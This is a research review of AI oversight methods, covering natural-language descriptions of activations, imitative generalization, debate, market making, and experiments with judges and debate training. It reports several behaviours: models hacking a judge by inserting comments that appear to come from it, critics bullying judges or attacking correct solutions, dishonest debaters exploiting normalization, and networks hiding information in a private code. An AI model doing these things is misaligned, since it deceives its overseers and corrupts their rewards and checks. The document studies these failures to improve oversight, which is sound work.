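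As in imitative generalization, a description scores well only if its reader can use it. The AI model Claude wrote the first descriptions by guessing what a language model might be processing. Dubach's *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say* reports that after a first stage of training on these guesses, the descriptions accounted for about 30% to 40% of the variation in activations. AI Beat (2026) reports 60% to 80% for Claude models after the second stage, which rewarded rebuilding the activations accurately. A replication, *how robust are natural language autoencoders*, reached 70% on the open model Qwen with a fifth as much data.

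These percentages measure how much another network can recover from the text, not how much a person can. The two networks could develop a private code that hides extra information in harmless-looking phrases, and training includes a penalty meant to discourage this. People can also read meaning into words that the second network ignores. Dubach notes that the headings and explanatory style of Claude's guesses survive the second stage of training, so at least the style of a description comes from the guesses and not from the activation.

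Each description also covers only what the model is processing at one moment. That could be useful for annotating a network, but *z* has to hold general lessons. To learn when energy arguments work better than force arguments, someone would still have to collect descriptions from many physics problems and find the pattern.

*Retrieval is Enough (2026)* asks whether interpretability methods that require training find anything that simpler tools can't. Its system, HARP, lets a language model search a database of activations and run simple linear tests on them. HARP did well enough that the paper calls for new benchmarks that retrieval alone can't solve. If interpretability tools work mostly by looking up similar examples, their users are largely going back to the data, which *z* was supposed to make unnecessary.

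It is also hard to tell whether an interpretation is right. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents (2026)* tests whether an automated system can reproduce the explanations human researchers gave in six studies of neural networks. Such a test can show that a system matches human understanding, but not that it can teach people anything new. An alternative is to test whether an explanation helps people make better predictions, which doesn't require anyone to know the right explanation beforehand.

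A model might also teach people directly. Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025), in *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, propose conversations in which a model tracks what a person understands and helps them learn its concepts, including ones no human has. They acknowledge that this may be less complete than inspecting the network's internals, and that it is less suitable when the stakes are high and the model might be deceptive. A debate could add an opponent to challenge what the model teaches, but the judge would still depend on that opponent to notice what the model left out.

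### Fitting data with plain text

Recent work has made text easier to optimize. A language model can read a record of what went wrong and propose a sensible edit, which partly makes up for the lack of a gradient. *GEPA (2025)* uses this approach to improve a model's written instructions. Across six tasks, these instructions beat a standard reinforcement learning method by 6% on average and by up to 20%, while using up to 35 times fewer attempts. Written instructions compared less favorably with reinforcement learning in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments.

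In both cases, though, the instructions were for a model that had already learned a great deal. The instruction "check whether energy is conserved" can improve a model's answers without explaining the physics, because the model has already learned it. For human readers, *z* has to supply whatever they don't already know, which for a subject like protein folding could be nearly everything. GEPA's results are therefore good evidence that a search can find useful text, but much weaker evidence that text can replace what a network has learned.

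*HypoEval (2025)* provides some evidence about the step from *D* to *D′*. Its system generates written hypotheses about what makes a text good, then uses them to score other texts. Without further training of the model, its scores agreed with human ratings at least as well as those of the best earlier methods. They also remained accurate on data unlike the data used to generate the hypotheses. Imitative generalization needs this from *z*, but judging writing is an easy case because people already have the relevant concepts.

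According to *From Reasoning to Learning (2025)*, a survey of research on generating hypotheses, language models can easily write hypotheses in ordinary language, but its ambiguity makes the hypotheses hard to evaluate. One benchmark has 1,200 pairs of facts and rules that experts wrote on subjects from zoology to physics. It scores a model's rule by how closely the wording matches the expert's, so a correct rule in unusual words can lose points.

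Imitative generalization penalizes a vague rule that leaves people unsure how to label the photos in *D*, though it doesn't compare wording. But some ambiguities affect the labels only in *D′*. "Wolf-like" could refer to a dog's face or to its grey coat. If every husky in *D* has both, labellers who read the word differently will still agree on all of them, and the search won't favor a clearer description. They will disagree when *D′* contains a husky with a red coat.

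## Can a debate judge how plausible the whole learned model is?

People can score how well *z* fits *D* one photo at a time, but they have to judge the plausibility of *z* as a whole. In the husky examples, people supplied a number, such as −5, which nobody could do for a *z* with a million statements. Irving described this problem in January 2021, in notes that appeared in April 2022 as *Learning the smooth prior*. The notes include replies by Rohin Shah and comments by Evan Hubinger, two other AI safety researchers.

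The most direct reading of *P*(*z*) is the probability that every statement in *z* is true. As *Notes on Learning the Prior* points out, this probability can be tiny even if each statement is almost certain. A thousand independent statements that are each 99% likely have a 0.99<sup>1000</sup> chance of all being true, or about 4 in 100,000. But if the thousand statements are rewordings of a single one, they are true or false together, so the chance stays at about 99%.

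The log prior is about −10 in one case and −0.01 in the other. The wolf-like description of a husky beat the rule about white pixels by 15, so an error of 10 could easily decide the outcome of a search. With 10,000 statements, the error could be as large as 100.

The guidebook that listed the breeds in 95 photos had a log prior of −437 because it made 95 separate guesses. If a judge counted the whole list as a single 1-in-100 guess, the guidebook's log prior would be −4.6 and it would win the search, although it is useless for *D′*. This mistake would be obvious with a plain list, but when statements partly overlap, it is hard to tell how many separate guesses *z* contains.

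A single statement that is certainly false makes *P*(*z*) zero. Irving therefore suggests attaching probabilities to the statements, so that *z* can express uncertainty. People would still have to combine the probabilities.

People form opinions about whole books, and Irving thinks they do so by relying on a few statements whose connections are simple enough to think through. In a debate, a dishonest debater could choose those statements. To attack a good *z*, it could quote 200 rewordings of one 99% likely statement as if they were independent, and argue that there is only a 13% chance that they are all true.

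### From huskies to tomatoes

The judge might try to sort the statements into groups of rewordings, give each group one probability, and multiply. Irving gives an example where this fails. It starts with a sentence describing huskies as large, fluffy dogs that look like wolves. Each later sentence changes a few words, so that "large" becomes "big" and the resemblance to wolves becomes a close relation to them. After many such steps, the chain ends at "Tomatoes are usually red."

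Suppose each sentence is 90% likely to be true. The first four are about 90% likely to all be true, because they say nearly the same thing. Adding the sentence about tomatoes lowers this to about 81%, because tomatoes have almost nothing to do with huskies. But the chain has no point where the sentences stop being about huskies. The probability that the whole chain is true is 81% if the judge divides it into two independent groups, 73% with three groups, and 35% with ten.

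A language model can produce chains like this by representing two sentences as lists of numbers and moving gradually from one list to the other, generating a sentence at each step. According to *Notes on Learning the Prior*, Bowman and colleagues tried this and found that the sentences in between were almost always grammatical and often kept to a consistent topic over short stretches. One of their chains went directly from "i can't do it" to "i can do it", and a *z* that included both claims would have a probability of zero.

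The judge could avoid groups by asking how likely each sentence is if the one before it is true. Suppose there are 100 sentences, each depending only on the one before, and the first is 90% likely to be true. If each sentence makes the next 99.9% likely, there is an 82% chance that all 100 are true. If each makes the next 99% likely, the chance is 33%. Neighbouring sentences differ by a word or two, and few people could tell whether 99.9% or 99% was right.

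### Halving *z*

Shah thought an ordinary debate might be enough. In his example, one debater, whom we can call Alice, says *P*(*z*) is 10<sup>−30</sup>. She splits *z* into halves and gives the first a probability of 10<sup>−13</sup>, and the second 10<sup>−17</sup> if the first is true. The other debater, Bob, agrees about the first half but gives the second 10<sup>−11</sup>, so he says *P*(*z*) is 10<sup>−24</sup>. They then split the second half, and keep splitting the part they disagree about until it is a single sentence. For a *z* with a million sentences, this takes 20 rounds.

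Suppose the last sentence of *z* is "a husky is a type of dog". Alice says it is 99% likely given the rest of *z*, because it is 99% likely by itself and nothing else in *z* materially changes that.

Irving replied that the debaters do almost all the work, and the judge sees only one or two statements at the end. The method therefore seems to assume that judgments about one or two statements at a time are enough to determine *P*(*z*). Shah agreed that the judge could not decide the last step immediately, since the probability of the disputed sentence depends on everything else in *z*. He proposed continuing with a standard debate in which both sides can quote *z*. If Bob thinks another sentence makes the husky sentence doubtful, he can show it to the judge.

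That works if the disputed sentence depends on a few others that Bob can quote. Suppose instead that it is 50% likely by itself, and each of a thousand other sentences multiplies its odds by 1.01. Any one of them raises its probability only to 50.2%, but all thousand raise it to 99.995%. If Alice says that nothing in *z* makes a material difference, Bob can't refute her by quoting any single sentence.

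Shah asked whether this objection would also count against every debate that draws on a large document. Irving answered that people may be able to check debates about some questions but not others. Neither knew what the transcript of a debate about *P*(*z*) would look like. Irving took this as evidence that no suitable debate may exist, or at least that finding one would take work.

Only having to compare candidates doesn't help the search much. If two versions of *z* differ by one sentence, the ratio of their priors still depends on how well that sentence fits with all the others. Small errors also build up. If people overrate each of 10,000 successive edits by 1%, the final *z* will seem about 10<sup>43</sup> times more plausible than it should.

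### Three coins

Irving hoped that some version of an *n*-way assumption would hold, under which *P*(*z*) can be computed from the probabilities of groups of *n* statements. If *n* were two or three, people could judge each group. He did not know how to do the computation, but he was encouraged by the example of a random walk. Once we know where the walker is at noon, knowing where it was in the morning doesn't help us predict the afternoon, so it is enough to know how pairs of positions are related. A well-chosen statement might separate parts of *z* in a similar way.

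The assumption is false if taken literally. Suppose *z* contains three statements, each saying that one of three coins shows heads. Someone tosses the first two coins fairly, then either tosses the third fairly too or places it so that the number of heads is even. Placing it this way gives four equally likely results, three with two heads and one with none.

| Probability of heads on | Third coin tossed | Third coin placed |
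|---|---|---|
| Any one coin | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Any two coins | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| All three coins | 1/8 | 0 |

A judge who knows the probability for every coin and every pair still can't tell whether *z* has a one in eight chance of being true or no chance at all. A dishonest debater could cite the probabilities for the pairs as evidence that *z* is plausible. Checking larger groups doesn't remove the problem. If someone tosses *n* coins and places one more to make the number of heads even, any *n* of the *n* + 1 coins behave as if all the coins were independent.

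*Notes on Learning the Prior* makes the same argument with a four-sided die. In that version, one of the three statements has probability 1/2 in one case and 1/4 in the other, so a judge who also checked single statements could tell the cases apart. With the coins, each statement on its own also has the same probability in both cases.

*Formalizing the presumption of independence* (2022) describes an estimation method that uses a similar assumption. The method tracks how quantities vary together in groups up to a chosen size, and treats any further dependence as zero. If it tracked only pairs of coins, it would estimate 1/8 in both cases. The paper uses the method to illustrate how to estimate quantities that are very hard to compute exactly, with an estimate available at any point in the calculation.

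Debaters could use a similar default and treat statements as independent until someone shows they aren't. An honest debater could then correct the estimate for the coins by explaining how the third one was placed. But the debater might know that a thousand statements can't all be true without being able to find the reason, much as it can know that an obfuscated argument is wrong without finding the error.

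### Living with an inexact assumption

Even if the assumption is a good approximation, Shah expected sufficiently capable debaters to eventually find misleading arguments that exploit its inaccuracy. He saw three ways to deal with this. Developers could show that no such arguments exist, or find a way to block them. They could accept the arguments, on the grounds that a slightly wrong prior does little harm in practice. Or they could increase *n* as the debaters became more capable, to keep the chance that debaters find a misleading argument very low.

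Increasing *n* soon becomes impractical. A thousand statements form about 500,000 pairs, 166 million groups of three and 8 trillion groups of five. A model could imitate people's judgments about most of these groups, but people would still have to judge some of them well, which gets harder as the groups get larger.

Whether a slightly wrong prior does harm depends on the margin. Overrating the white-pixel rule by a factor of 100 would add only 4.6 to its log prior, which would not close its gap of 15. But the prior matters most where *D* leaves a question open, and a dishonest debater would look for the largest error it could cause.

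Irving favoured a softer version of the claim that there are no damaging arguments, though he also thought the whole method might not work. He compared this version to a guarantee in computer arithmetic. A "backward stable" calculation makes rounding errors, but its result is the exact answer to a problem very close to the one it was given. No adversary, however intelligent, can find an input that violates this guarantee. A suitable margin might similarly protect estimates of *P*(*z*) from debaters of any ability.

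Mathematicians can prove how large the errors in computer arithmetic can get. Irving said people would need the same kind of understanding of how the *n*-way assumption fails before they could know what safety margin to add.

### Lying via normalization

If exactly one of a set of possibilities is true, their probabilities must add up to 1. Adjusting them so that they do is called normalization. A debater can break this rule without contradicting itself in any one debate, which Irving calls lying via normalization. He imagines a closed loop of statements too long for one debate to cover, where the dishonest debater makes whichever part comes up sound likely.

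Suppose a machine has failed and there are 1,000 equally likely causes, of which exactly one is real. Each cause has a 0.1% chance. Each debate is about one cause, and the dishonest debater always gives it a 1% chance, claiming it is likelier than most. No single debate contains a contradiction, but the debater's probabilities for all 1,000 causes add up to 10 instead of 1.

Ordinary cross-examination would not expose this, because it tests whether a debater is consistent within one debate. At the start of his notes, Irving suspected that the best form of imitative generalization might be debate with cross-examination. By the end he doubted this, because a working estimate of *P*(*z*) would have to include a check on normalization.

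He suggested sampling from around the loop. In the example, developers could ask about 50 random causes in separate conversations. The answers would average 1%, so multiplying by 1,000 would put the total probability at about 10 instead of 1. Training could then push the probabilities down. The number of questions needn't grow with the length of the loop, as long as the debater exaggerates everywhere. If it exaggerated only a few possibilities among billions, a random sample would probably miss them.

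### Stimulus and the minimum wage

Answers in separate debates can also contradict each other because they rely on different assumptions. Irving took an example from *Consistency about elasticities* (2021), a Marginal Revolution post in which the economist Tyler Cowen asks whether people who favour both government stimulus and a higher minimum wage hold consistent views about supply. Stimulus works well if supply is elastic, meaning that firms produce much more when prices rise. A higher minimum wage does little damage if supply is inelastic, so that firms hardly reduce output and employment when their costs rise.

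Suppose one person asks an AI system about stimulus, another asks it about the minimum wage, and it recommends both policies. If asked about supply, it tells the first person that supply is elastic and the second that it is inelastic. If both policies were part of the same debate, the opponent could go back to the point where the arguments separated, ask a saved copy of the system about supply, and show the judge the contradiction. If the policies were debated separately, neither judge would see it.

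Irving's intuition was that a good version of imitative generalization would search possible conversations for contradictions of this kind. Hubinger suggested a way to do this within debate, which he called cross-examination of the zeroth debater. The opponent may question a copy of the debater that has not yet seen the current question. Even if nobody had held a debate on stimulus, the opponent in the minimum wage debate could ask this copy whether stimulus works and why, then quote the reply.

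The opponent decides which questions to ask, so nobody has to compare every pair of debates, which for a million debates would be about 500 billion pairs. But the opponent has to know where to look, and the contradiction has to be small enough to show the judge. In the machine example, the opponent would have to quote at least 101 answers of 1% each to show that they add up to more than 100%.

Two answers that look contradictory may also both be right. Econlib's *Supply and aggregate supply are unrelated concepts* replies to Cowen that supply in one industry and supply in a whole economy share only a name. In the long run, it argues, supply is almost perfectly elastic in most industries and almost perfectly inelastic in the economy as a whole. Irving assumed this was correct only for the sake of the example. If debaters automatically lost for giving different answers about "supply", some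 would lose despite being correct. The judge would have to hear arguments about whether the two answers concern the same thing, as with the two meanings of "the iceberg".

### A market instead of a debate

Hubinger compared this kind of cross-examination with his 2020 proposal, *AI safety via market making*. In market making, one model predicts what a person will eventually think about a question. A second model, the adversary, looks for the argument that would move the person's opinion furthest from the prediction. If the prediction is 60% and the adversary finds an argument that would bring the person down to 30%, the adversary scores well and the first model learns to take that argument into account. Training continues until the prediction stops changing, as a price does when no trader can profit from moving it.

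The adversary can also quote the first model's answers to other questions. Suppose a person who can add only two numbers at a time wants the sum of a thousand numbers. The adversary quotes the model's totals for the two halves of the list, and the person adds them. If the result differs from the model's overall total, the adversary has found an argument that earns it reward. Training therefore penalizes contradictions between answers, and Hubinger suggested that such a market could be seen as a *z* that training keeps globally consistent.

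Answers can be consistent and still be wrong. In the comments on *AI safety via market making*, Shah imagined a model that believes both that 2 + 5 = 8 and that 8 − 5 = 2. Each follows from the other, so someone who can check only the step between them won't find the error. The long sum avoids this problem because each half of the list is shorter than the whole, and the halving ends at single numbers that the person can see. Shah doubted that most questions have such simpler versions. He thought debate handled circular arguments better, since the opponent can show the judge the whole circle if it fits in the transcript.

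Another commenter pointed out that errors accumulate. If the overall total depends on a thousand earlier answers that are each 99.9% reliable, they will all be right only 37% of the time, and training may not reward the correct total.

Hubinger acknowledged that market making has the same weakness Irving had found in imitative generalization. If a contradiction is spread over too many answers to show to a person, nothing corrects it. The method assumes that every argument has a summary short enough for a person to read, which Hubinger considered very similar to the *n*-way assumption. He suggested letting transcripts include links to longer texts, which the person could pass back to the model for help understanding them. In theory this would extend market making to every problem a computer can solve in finite time, but he called the practical implications very unclear.

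There is little experimental evidence. Holmes's *Demonstration of AI Safety via Market Making* (2024) showed that openly available language models could play the required roles, but it left out the training and did not evaluate whether the method works. *From Competition to Coordination* (2025) describes market making as trading that continues until prices reflect the traders' collective belief. If the traders share a mistaken belief, as models trained on similar data might, prices will reflect that too.

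### What later theory adds

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* helps explain why the whole of *z* is hard to debate. If Alice claims that all 1,000 statements in *z* are true, a single false one makes her wrong. Her claim has a sensitivity of 1,000, which is above any reasonable limit, so she would lose immediately.

The proof that no other rules can do much better assumes that the questions at the leaves are all different. If they were all the same, a single check would settle all thousand claims. The claims in the chain from huskies to tomatoes are neither fully independent nor identical, and the theorem doesn't cover that case. The paper also deals with whether a claim is true, while the search depends on how plausible people find *z* before seeing the data.

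Prover-estimator debate comes closer, because the estimator's probabilities for combinations of sub-claims could represent the difference between the tossed coin and the placed one. But the method of Brown-Cohen and colleagues is practical only when a claim is split into a small number of sub-claims, and a thousand statements have about 10<sup>301</sup> combinations. If the prover splits *z* into small groups, the estimator never describes how statements in different groups depend on each other. The rules also check only that the estimator's probabilities are consistent from one round to the next, so its probabilities in separate debates could still contradict each other.

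The theory of Lechner and colleagues does not say how a judge could estimate the plausibility of a whole *z*.

*Notes on Learning the Prior* proposed studying which patterns of dependence make the *n*-way assumption fail. Developers might then be able to exclude arguments that use those patterns, or prove that such arguments always have a much simpler rebuttal. The post left open whether this was worth pursuing or whether researchers should work directly on interpreting networks.

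In a comment on the post, Irving doubted that interpretability would avoid the problem. Much of a model's knowledge is statistical, and he did not see how people could understand it without some simplifying assumption. He saw two remaining ways to make the method safe. The probabilities people compute under the *n*-way assumption might be close enough to the model's own for safety margins to cover the difference. Or researchers might find a reliable way to elicit a model's knowledge, and restrict the model to acting on knowledge that people can interpret. None of the later theory shows how to do either.

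## What have experiments with judges shown?

Most experiments on debate test something simpler than the plausibility of a whole *z*. A judge answers questions with and without a debate, and the experimenters, who know the right answers, count how often the judge is right. Some experimenters found large gains and others found none. Much of the difference comes from what the judge can rely on when the debaters disagree, such as evidence neither side can forge, the judge's existing beliefs, or the ability to check an answer.

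### Pixels that nobody can forge

In a 2018 experiment by Irving and colleagues, a small neural network judged debates about which handwritten digit a picture showed. Only the two debaters could see the whole picture. Each named a digit, one of them correctly, and then they took turns revealing pixels to the judge. The judge chose the digit that better fitted those pixels. The debaters were search programs that tried out many moves against the judge, so they needed no language or training.

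Given six random pixels, the judge recognised 59.4% of the digits. When the debaters chose the six pixels, the honest one won 88.9% of the time. With four pixels, the figures were 48.2% and 85.2%. The test was strict because the dishonest debater won if any of the nine wrong digits could beat the right one, though it had to name its digit first. When it could win with any wrong digit the judge chose, the honest debater won only 74.4% of the six-pixel games. Keeping its claim open helped the dishonest debater, as it did with the two meanings of "the iceberg".

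The lies that still worked mostly involved eights and nines, such as claiming that a 5 was an 8. Debaters could reveal only pixels that were part of the digit, so the honest debater could not show the judge an empty spot where an 8 would have a stroke. Irving and colleagues thought this was probably why those lies worked.

### Quotations from a hidden story

Later experiments used a story instead of a picture. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used hard comprehension questions about science-fiction stories of around 28,000 characters. The debaters, most of them from New York University's debate team, could read the story, but the judge could not. On each turn a debater could write 750 characters, including up to 250 quoted from the story, and the software marked the quotations as matching the text.

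For comparison, some judges questioned a single adviser, an arrangement called consultancy. The adviser argued for the right answer half the time and for a wrong answer the other half, and the judge didn't know which.

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) ran a similar experiment with language models as debaters and both people and models as judges. Some judges saw only the question and the two possible answers.

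| Debaters and judges | No help | One adviser | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judging people (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 74% | 84% |
| People judging GPT-4 (Michael and colleagues) | Not measured | 80% | 78% |
| People judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| Models judging models (Khan and colleagues) | 48% | 54% | 76% |

Debates between people revealed only 3.5% of the story on average, so the judges were not simply reading it in pieces. Many of the judges' wrong answers came from mistakes that better debaters or more patient judges could avoid. In 46% of the debates where the judge chose wrongly, the honest debater left out an important piece of evidence, and in a third the judge stopped too soon.

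GPT-4 debated badly. It quoted much less than people did, and 35% of what it quoted in debates had already been quoted. It was also bad at persuading judges of wrong answers. When it was their only adviser, judges were right 87% of the time if it argued for the wrong answer and 74% if it argued for the right one. This made using a single adviser look better than it would have with a more skilful model.

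Khan and colleagues strengthened their models' arguments by generating up to 16 versions of each and keeping the most persuasive. Judges became more accurate as debaters became more persuasive, but less accurate as a single adviser did. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least when the debaters are models that developers had already trained to be honest and can quote from the source text.

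### Why quotations make the task easier

Judges need no expertise to use a verified quotation. If one debater says the captain left the ship and the other quotes a line in which he is still aboard, the judge only has to read the line to settle the dispute. Khan and colleagues acknowledge that without the quotation tool, the dishonest debater could invent a story in which its answer was right, and the judge would have no way to tell.

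The judge in these experiments lacks only information. Someone supervising a more capable AI system may see everything the system sees and still not understand it, like the judges in the physics debates. Giving such a supervisor a document would not help. Khan and colleagues also note that strong models may have "parametric knowledge", which they absorbed in training and cannot easily cite. An example is knowing how often the energy method works.

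Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested debate on nine sets of questions, with Gemini Pro 1.5 as the debaters and four language models as judges. In three sets, where only the debaters could see an article containing the answer, all but the weakest judge did better with debate than with a single adviser or no help. Every judge did better still when it could read the article itself.

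In the other six sets, the judge saw everything the debaters saw. Debate still beat a single adviser, but it was hardly better than letting the judge answer alone. On the text questions, GPT-3.5 did somewhat better with a debate and Gemini Pro 1.0 showed no clear difference. Gemini Pro 1.5, which was judging copies of itself, did worse.

### An adviser that lies half the time

Debate beats a single adviser in almost all of these experiments, partly because the adviser has to argue for the wrong answer half the time. In Michael and colleagues' experiment, advisers arguing for the wrong answer deceived judges 40% of the time. Judges were right 74% of the time overall, so they must have been right about 88% of the time when the adviser argued for the right answer.

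An adviser that could choose its own answer would usually pick the right one. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the adviser model chose correctly on 84% of the text questions without an article. Michael and colleagues' judges were right 88% of the time when a human adviser argued for the correct answer and 60% of the time when the adviser argued for the wrong one. If they had responded the same way to an adviser that chose correctly 84% of the time, their accuracy would have been 0.84 × 88% + 0.16 × 60%, or about 84%, the same as with debate.

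Kenton and colleagues (2024) also compared advisers and debaters that defended the answer they would have chosen themselves. On questions without an article, their strongest judge was about as accurate with an adviser as with a debate, and weaker judges were less accurate with a debate. But judges believed a single adviser about as readily when it was wrong as when it was right. In debates, they rejected somewhat more right answers but also many more wrong ones. Rejecting wrong answers matters in training because a model rewarded for a wrong answer learns to repeat it.

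### Judges who can see the whole problem

Research in 2026 has concentrated on judges that lack ability rather than information. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) had a strong model solve programming problems and visual puzzles, and a weaker model judge whether each solution was correct. In the baseline, an adviser defended its own solution. In the debates, a critic also gave its own verdict on the solution, with reasons. Neither the adviser nor the critic had to defend an answer it judged to be wrong.

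Elasky and colleagues scored judges by macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong solutions, so a judge can't do well by accepting everything. Adding the critic raised the score by 14 to 16 points for three of five pairs of models, although one of these gained only 7 points with a simpler prompt. The other two pairs showed no clear change.

The gap in problem-solving ability between debater and judge does not explain why debate helps some judges and not others. In one pair of Qwen models, the debater could solve 73.7% of the programming problems by itself and the judge 65.2%. In a pair of gpt-oss models, the figures were 67.7% and 59.0%. The gaps are nearly the same, but debate helped only the Qwen judge.

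Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge checked the critic's claims. For example, the judge could work through an input on which the critic said a program fails. In these pairs of critic and judge, the judge accepted fewer wrong solutions and rejected almost no additional right ones. In the two pairs that did not benefit, the critic was no better than the judge at spotting errors. The judges in those pairs also did far less checking once they had the critic's opinion, which they summarised as testimony.

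Elasky and colleagues acknowledge that five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but their explanation fits the 2024 finding that Gemini Pro 1.5 gained nothing from debates between copies of itself. Elasky and colleagues also found that further rounds of rebuttal made no measurable difference to the judge, so one independent critique provided nearly all the benefit.

### Mediation instead of debate

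The July 2026 paper *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* reports worse results for debate. The researchers asked pairs of strong models difficult multiple-choice questions in science and other fields, and kept 620 on which the two models disagreed and exactly one was right. In the debates, each model defended its first answer for five turns. In the alternative method, the models looked for the source of their disagreement, and either could adopt the other's answer. Two much weaker models served as judges.

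| How the judge reached an answer | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Alone | 19.6% |
| After a debate | 49.2% |
| After reading two independent advisers | 57.0% |
| After the models tried to resolve their disagreement | 62.1% |

The debates apparently helped these judges only by narrowing the choice to two answers. Exactly one of the two was right, so guessing between them would have scored 50%, enough to explain the apparent 30-point gain over what the judges could do alone. Reading the two models' separate arguments was more useful than reading their debate.

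The judge contributes little to mediation's success. The models eventually agreed on at least 96% of the questions, and one of the two judges, GPT-4o-mini, accepted 605 of the 607 answers they agreed on. A judge like this would almost never notice a mistake that both models had settled on. Trusting the better model of each pair would have given 64.6% accuracy. The researchers assume that both models are trying to find the truth, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would make their method as vulnerable as debate.

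Differences in judges' ability explain part of the conflict with the more favourable studies. When the researchers tested three judges with one of the pairs, the weakest judge did 6.3 points better with mediation than with debate, but the other two did about three points better with debate.

### What judges believed beforehand

A judge can also fall back on existing beliefs, which may be wrong. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, from October 2026, describes experiments with 507 people and several language models as judges. The topics were developments in science and technology that few people know much about. About half the judges started with a true general belief about their topic and half with a false one, such as that supersonic airliners never existed.

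Each person first chose between two specific statements, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Each judged only one debate, so earlier debates couldn't influence their answers. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. Among people who instead questioned a single adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change small enough that it could be due to chance.

The 16-point increase probably overstates the effect. A group that starts at 41.3% on a choice between two statements would rise to 50% by guessing again, and with about 100 people in each condition, the 57.6% reached after the debate is not clearly above 50%. The evidence is stronger if we include a second group, who read the same kind of debate and then discussed it with others. Together, the two groups were right 61.3% of the time after reading, and the discussion did not improve accuracy. When the researchers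 combined several people's judgments in a vote that gave confident ones more weight, accuracy rose from 45.8% to 65.3%.

Results for the language models were mixed. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not statistically significant. Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. The stronger models already knew most of the answers, so a debate could help them less than it could help people who started near chance.

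The researchers also told some models to hold a false belief. Debate made Claude Sonnet 4 less accurate under this instruction (13.1% before, 8.1% after) and slightly more accurate when they gave it a true belief. Gemini 2.5 Pro corrected itself more often, rising from 3.5% to 20.2% despite the false belief. A model told to believe something may be following the instruction rather than weighing the arguments, so these figures are weak evidence of how models would revise their own beliefs.

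### Training debaters against a judge

In the experiments described so far, the models debated without learning from the judges' verdicts. But debate is a training method, and a judge who can handle ordinary arguments may not be able to handle those of models trained to win. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first significant gain in judge accuracy from training debaters. It used the same kind of questions about stories as the earlier studies, and the debaters again defended assigned answers.

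In more recent experiments, researchers let the model write its own answer and measure whether its answers improve. They are concerned that reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which trains a model on an AI judge's ratings, may teach the model to earn high ratings without being right. This is called reward hacking, or judge hacking when the model exploits a judge's weaknesses.

Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied AI debate in 2026 without training a model. For each of 28 problems in programming, logic and formal mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 replies to each critique. The group used these to see what would happen if the model learned to prefer the solutions that a weaker judge scored highest. On the programming problems, selecting for higher judge scores led to less accurate solutions. This did not happen when the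 judge also read a critique.

Choosing the most damaging critiques of each solution made almost no further difference. If this holds in real training, debate would need a critic but not one that learns alongside the debater, which would remove much of the reason for self-play. But Arcadia Alignment's method only selects among answers a model already gives to a single problem. In training, a model can also discover a trick that works on every problem and use it increasingly often.

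Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) saw this happen in full training runs at Google DeepMind, described in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. A model called Alice solved competition mathematics problems, and a weaker model, kept fixed throughout training, judged whether its final answer was right. Alice's reward was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that went in its favour. In the debate version, a copy of Alice called Bob read the solution and wrote a critique before the judge decided. Bob's reward was the remaining share. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure progress.

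Without Bob, Alice's answers improved at first and then got worse, while her rewards kept rising. She learned to insert comments that appeared to come from the judge. About 90% of her solutions contained these comments when training was 30% complete, and nearly all did by 60%. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500.

With Bob, the judge remained about as good at telling right answers from wrong ones, and Alice's accuracy stayed near its peak.

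| Training reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| The judge's verdict on Alice's solution | 72.6% |
| The judge's verdict after Bob's critique | 74.7% |
| The correct answers | 77.3% |

Debate closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts and training on correct answers. Peak accuracy differed by only two points, and Kenton and colleagues (2026) put more weight on the fact that accuracy lasted. On a task without known answers, developers couldn't tell when to stop training, so a method whose accuracy collapses after its peak is dangerous to use.

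The comparison is not perfectly controlled, because debate training used a quarter of the baseline's learning rate and only half of each batch trained Alice's solutions. At any given step, she had therefore learned less than in the baseline. But her accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and did not fall sharply afterwards.

### When the critic exploits the judge

Bob also hacked the judge in early runs without a word limit, where he wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every debate. Alice's accuracy then collapsed, according to Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, which has the same title as the paper. The successful runs limited Bob's critiques to between 50 and 150 words but let him reason privately at any length. Even with the limit, he used capital letters and demanded that the judge find a catastrophic flaw.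 The limit may also prevent him from explaining a subtle error.

Brown-Cohen and Kenton are not very troubled by Bob's dishonesty in itself, because developers would keep only Alice's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. Bob can therefore behave like a lawyer who argues one side regardless of the facts. Letting him do so departs from the original hope that both debaters would learn to be honest, and it works only if a correct solution is still Alice's best defence against unfair attacks.

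A concurrent project, reported in July 2026, trained a Qwen model on competition mathematics, with a much smaller Llama model as the judge. The proposed solutions became more accurate, and improved more than when the proposer trained without a critic. But the judge also rejected more and more correct solutions, because the critic had learned to condemn everything in harsh language. When the critic had two turns, it sometimes called a solution correct in the first and attacked it in the second, after the proposer's last chance to reply. Kenton and colleagues (2026) point out that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems before training, and think this led the researchers to limit how long it could reason. In their own experiment, the model had more to learn and the critic was allowed less text.

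The two projects agree that answers can improve even while a critic misleads the judge. One likely reason is that correct solutions still win more often than incorrect ones, even if both seldom win. The reward then still favors correct solutions, but more weakly, and it would mislead if a critic became equally convincing against both.

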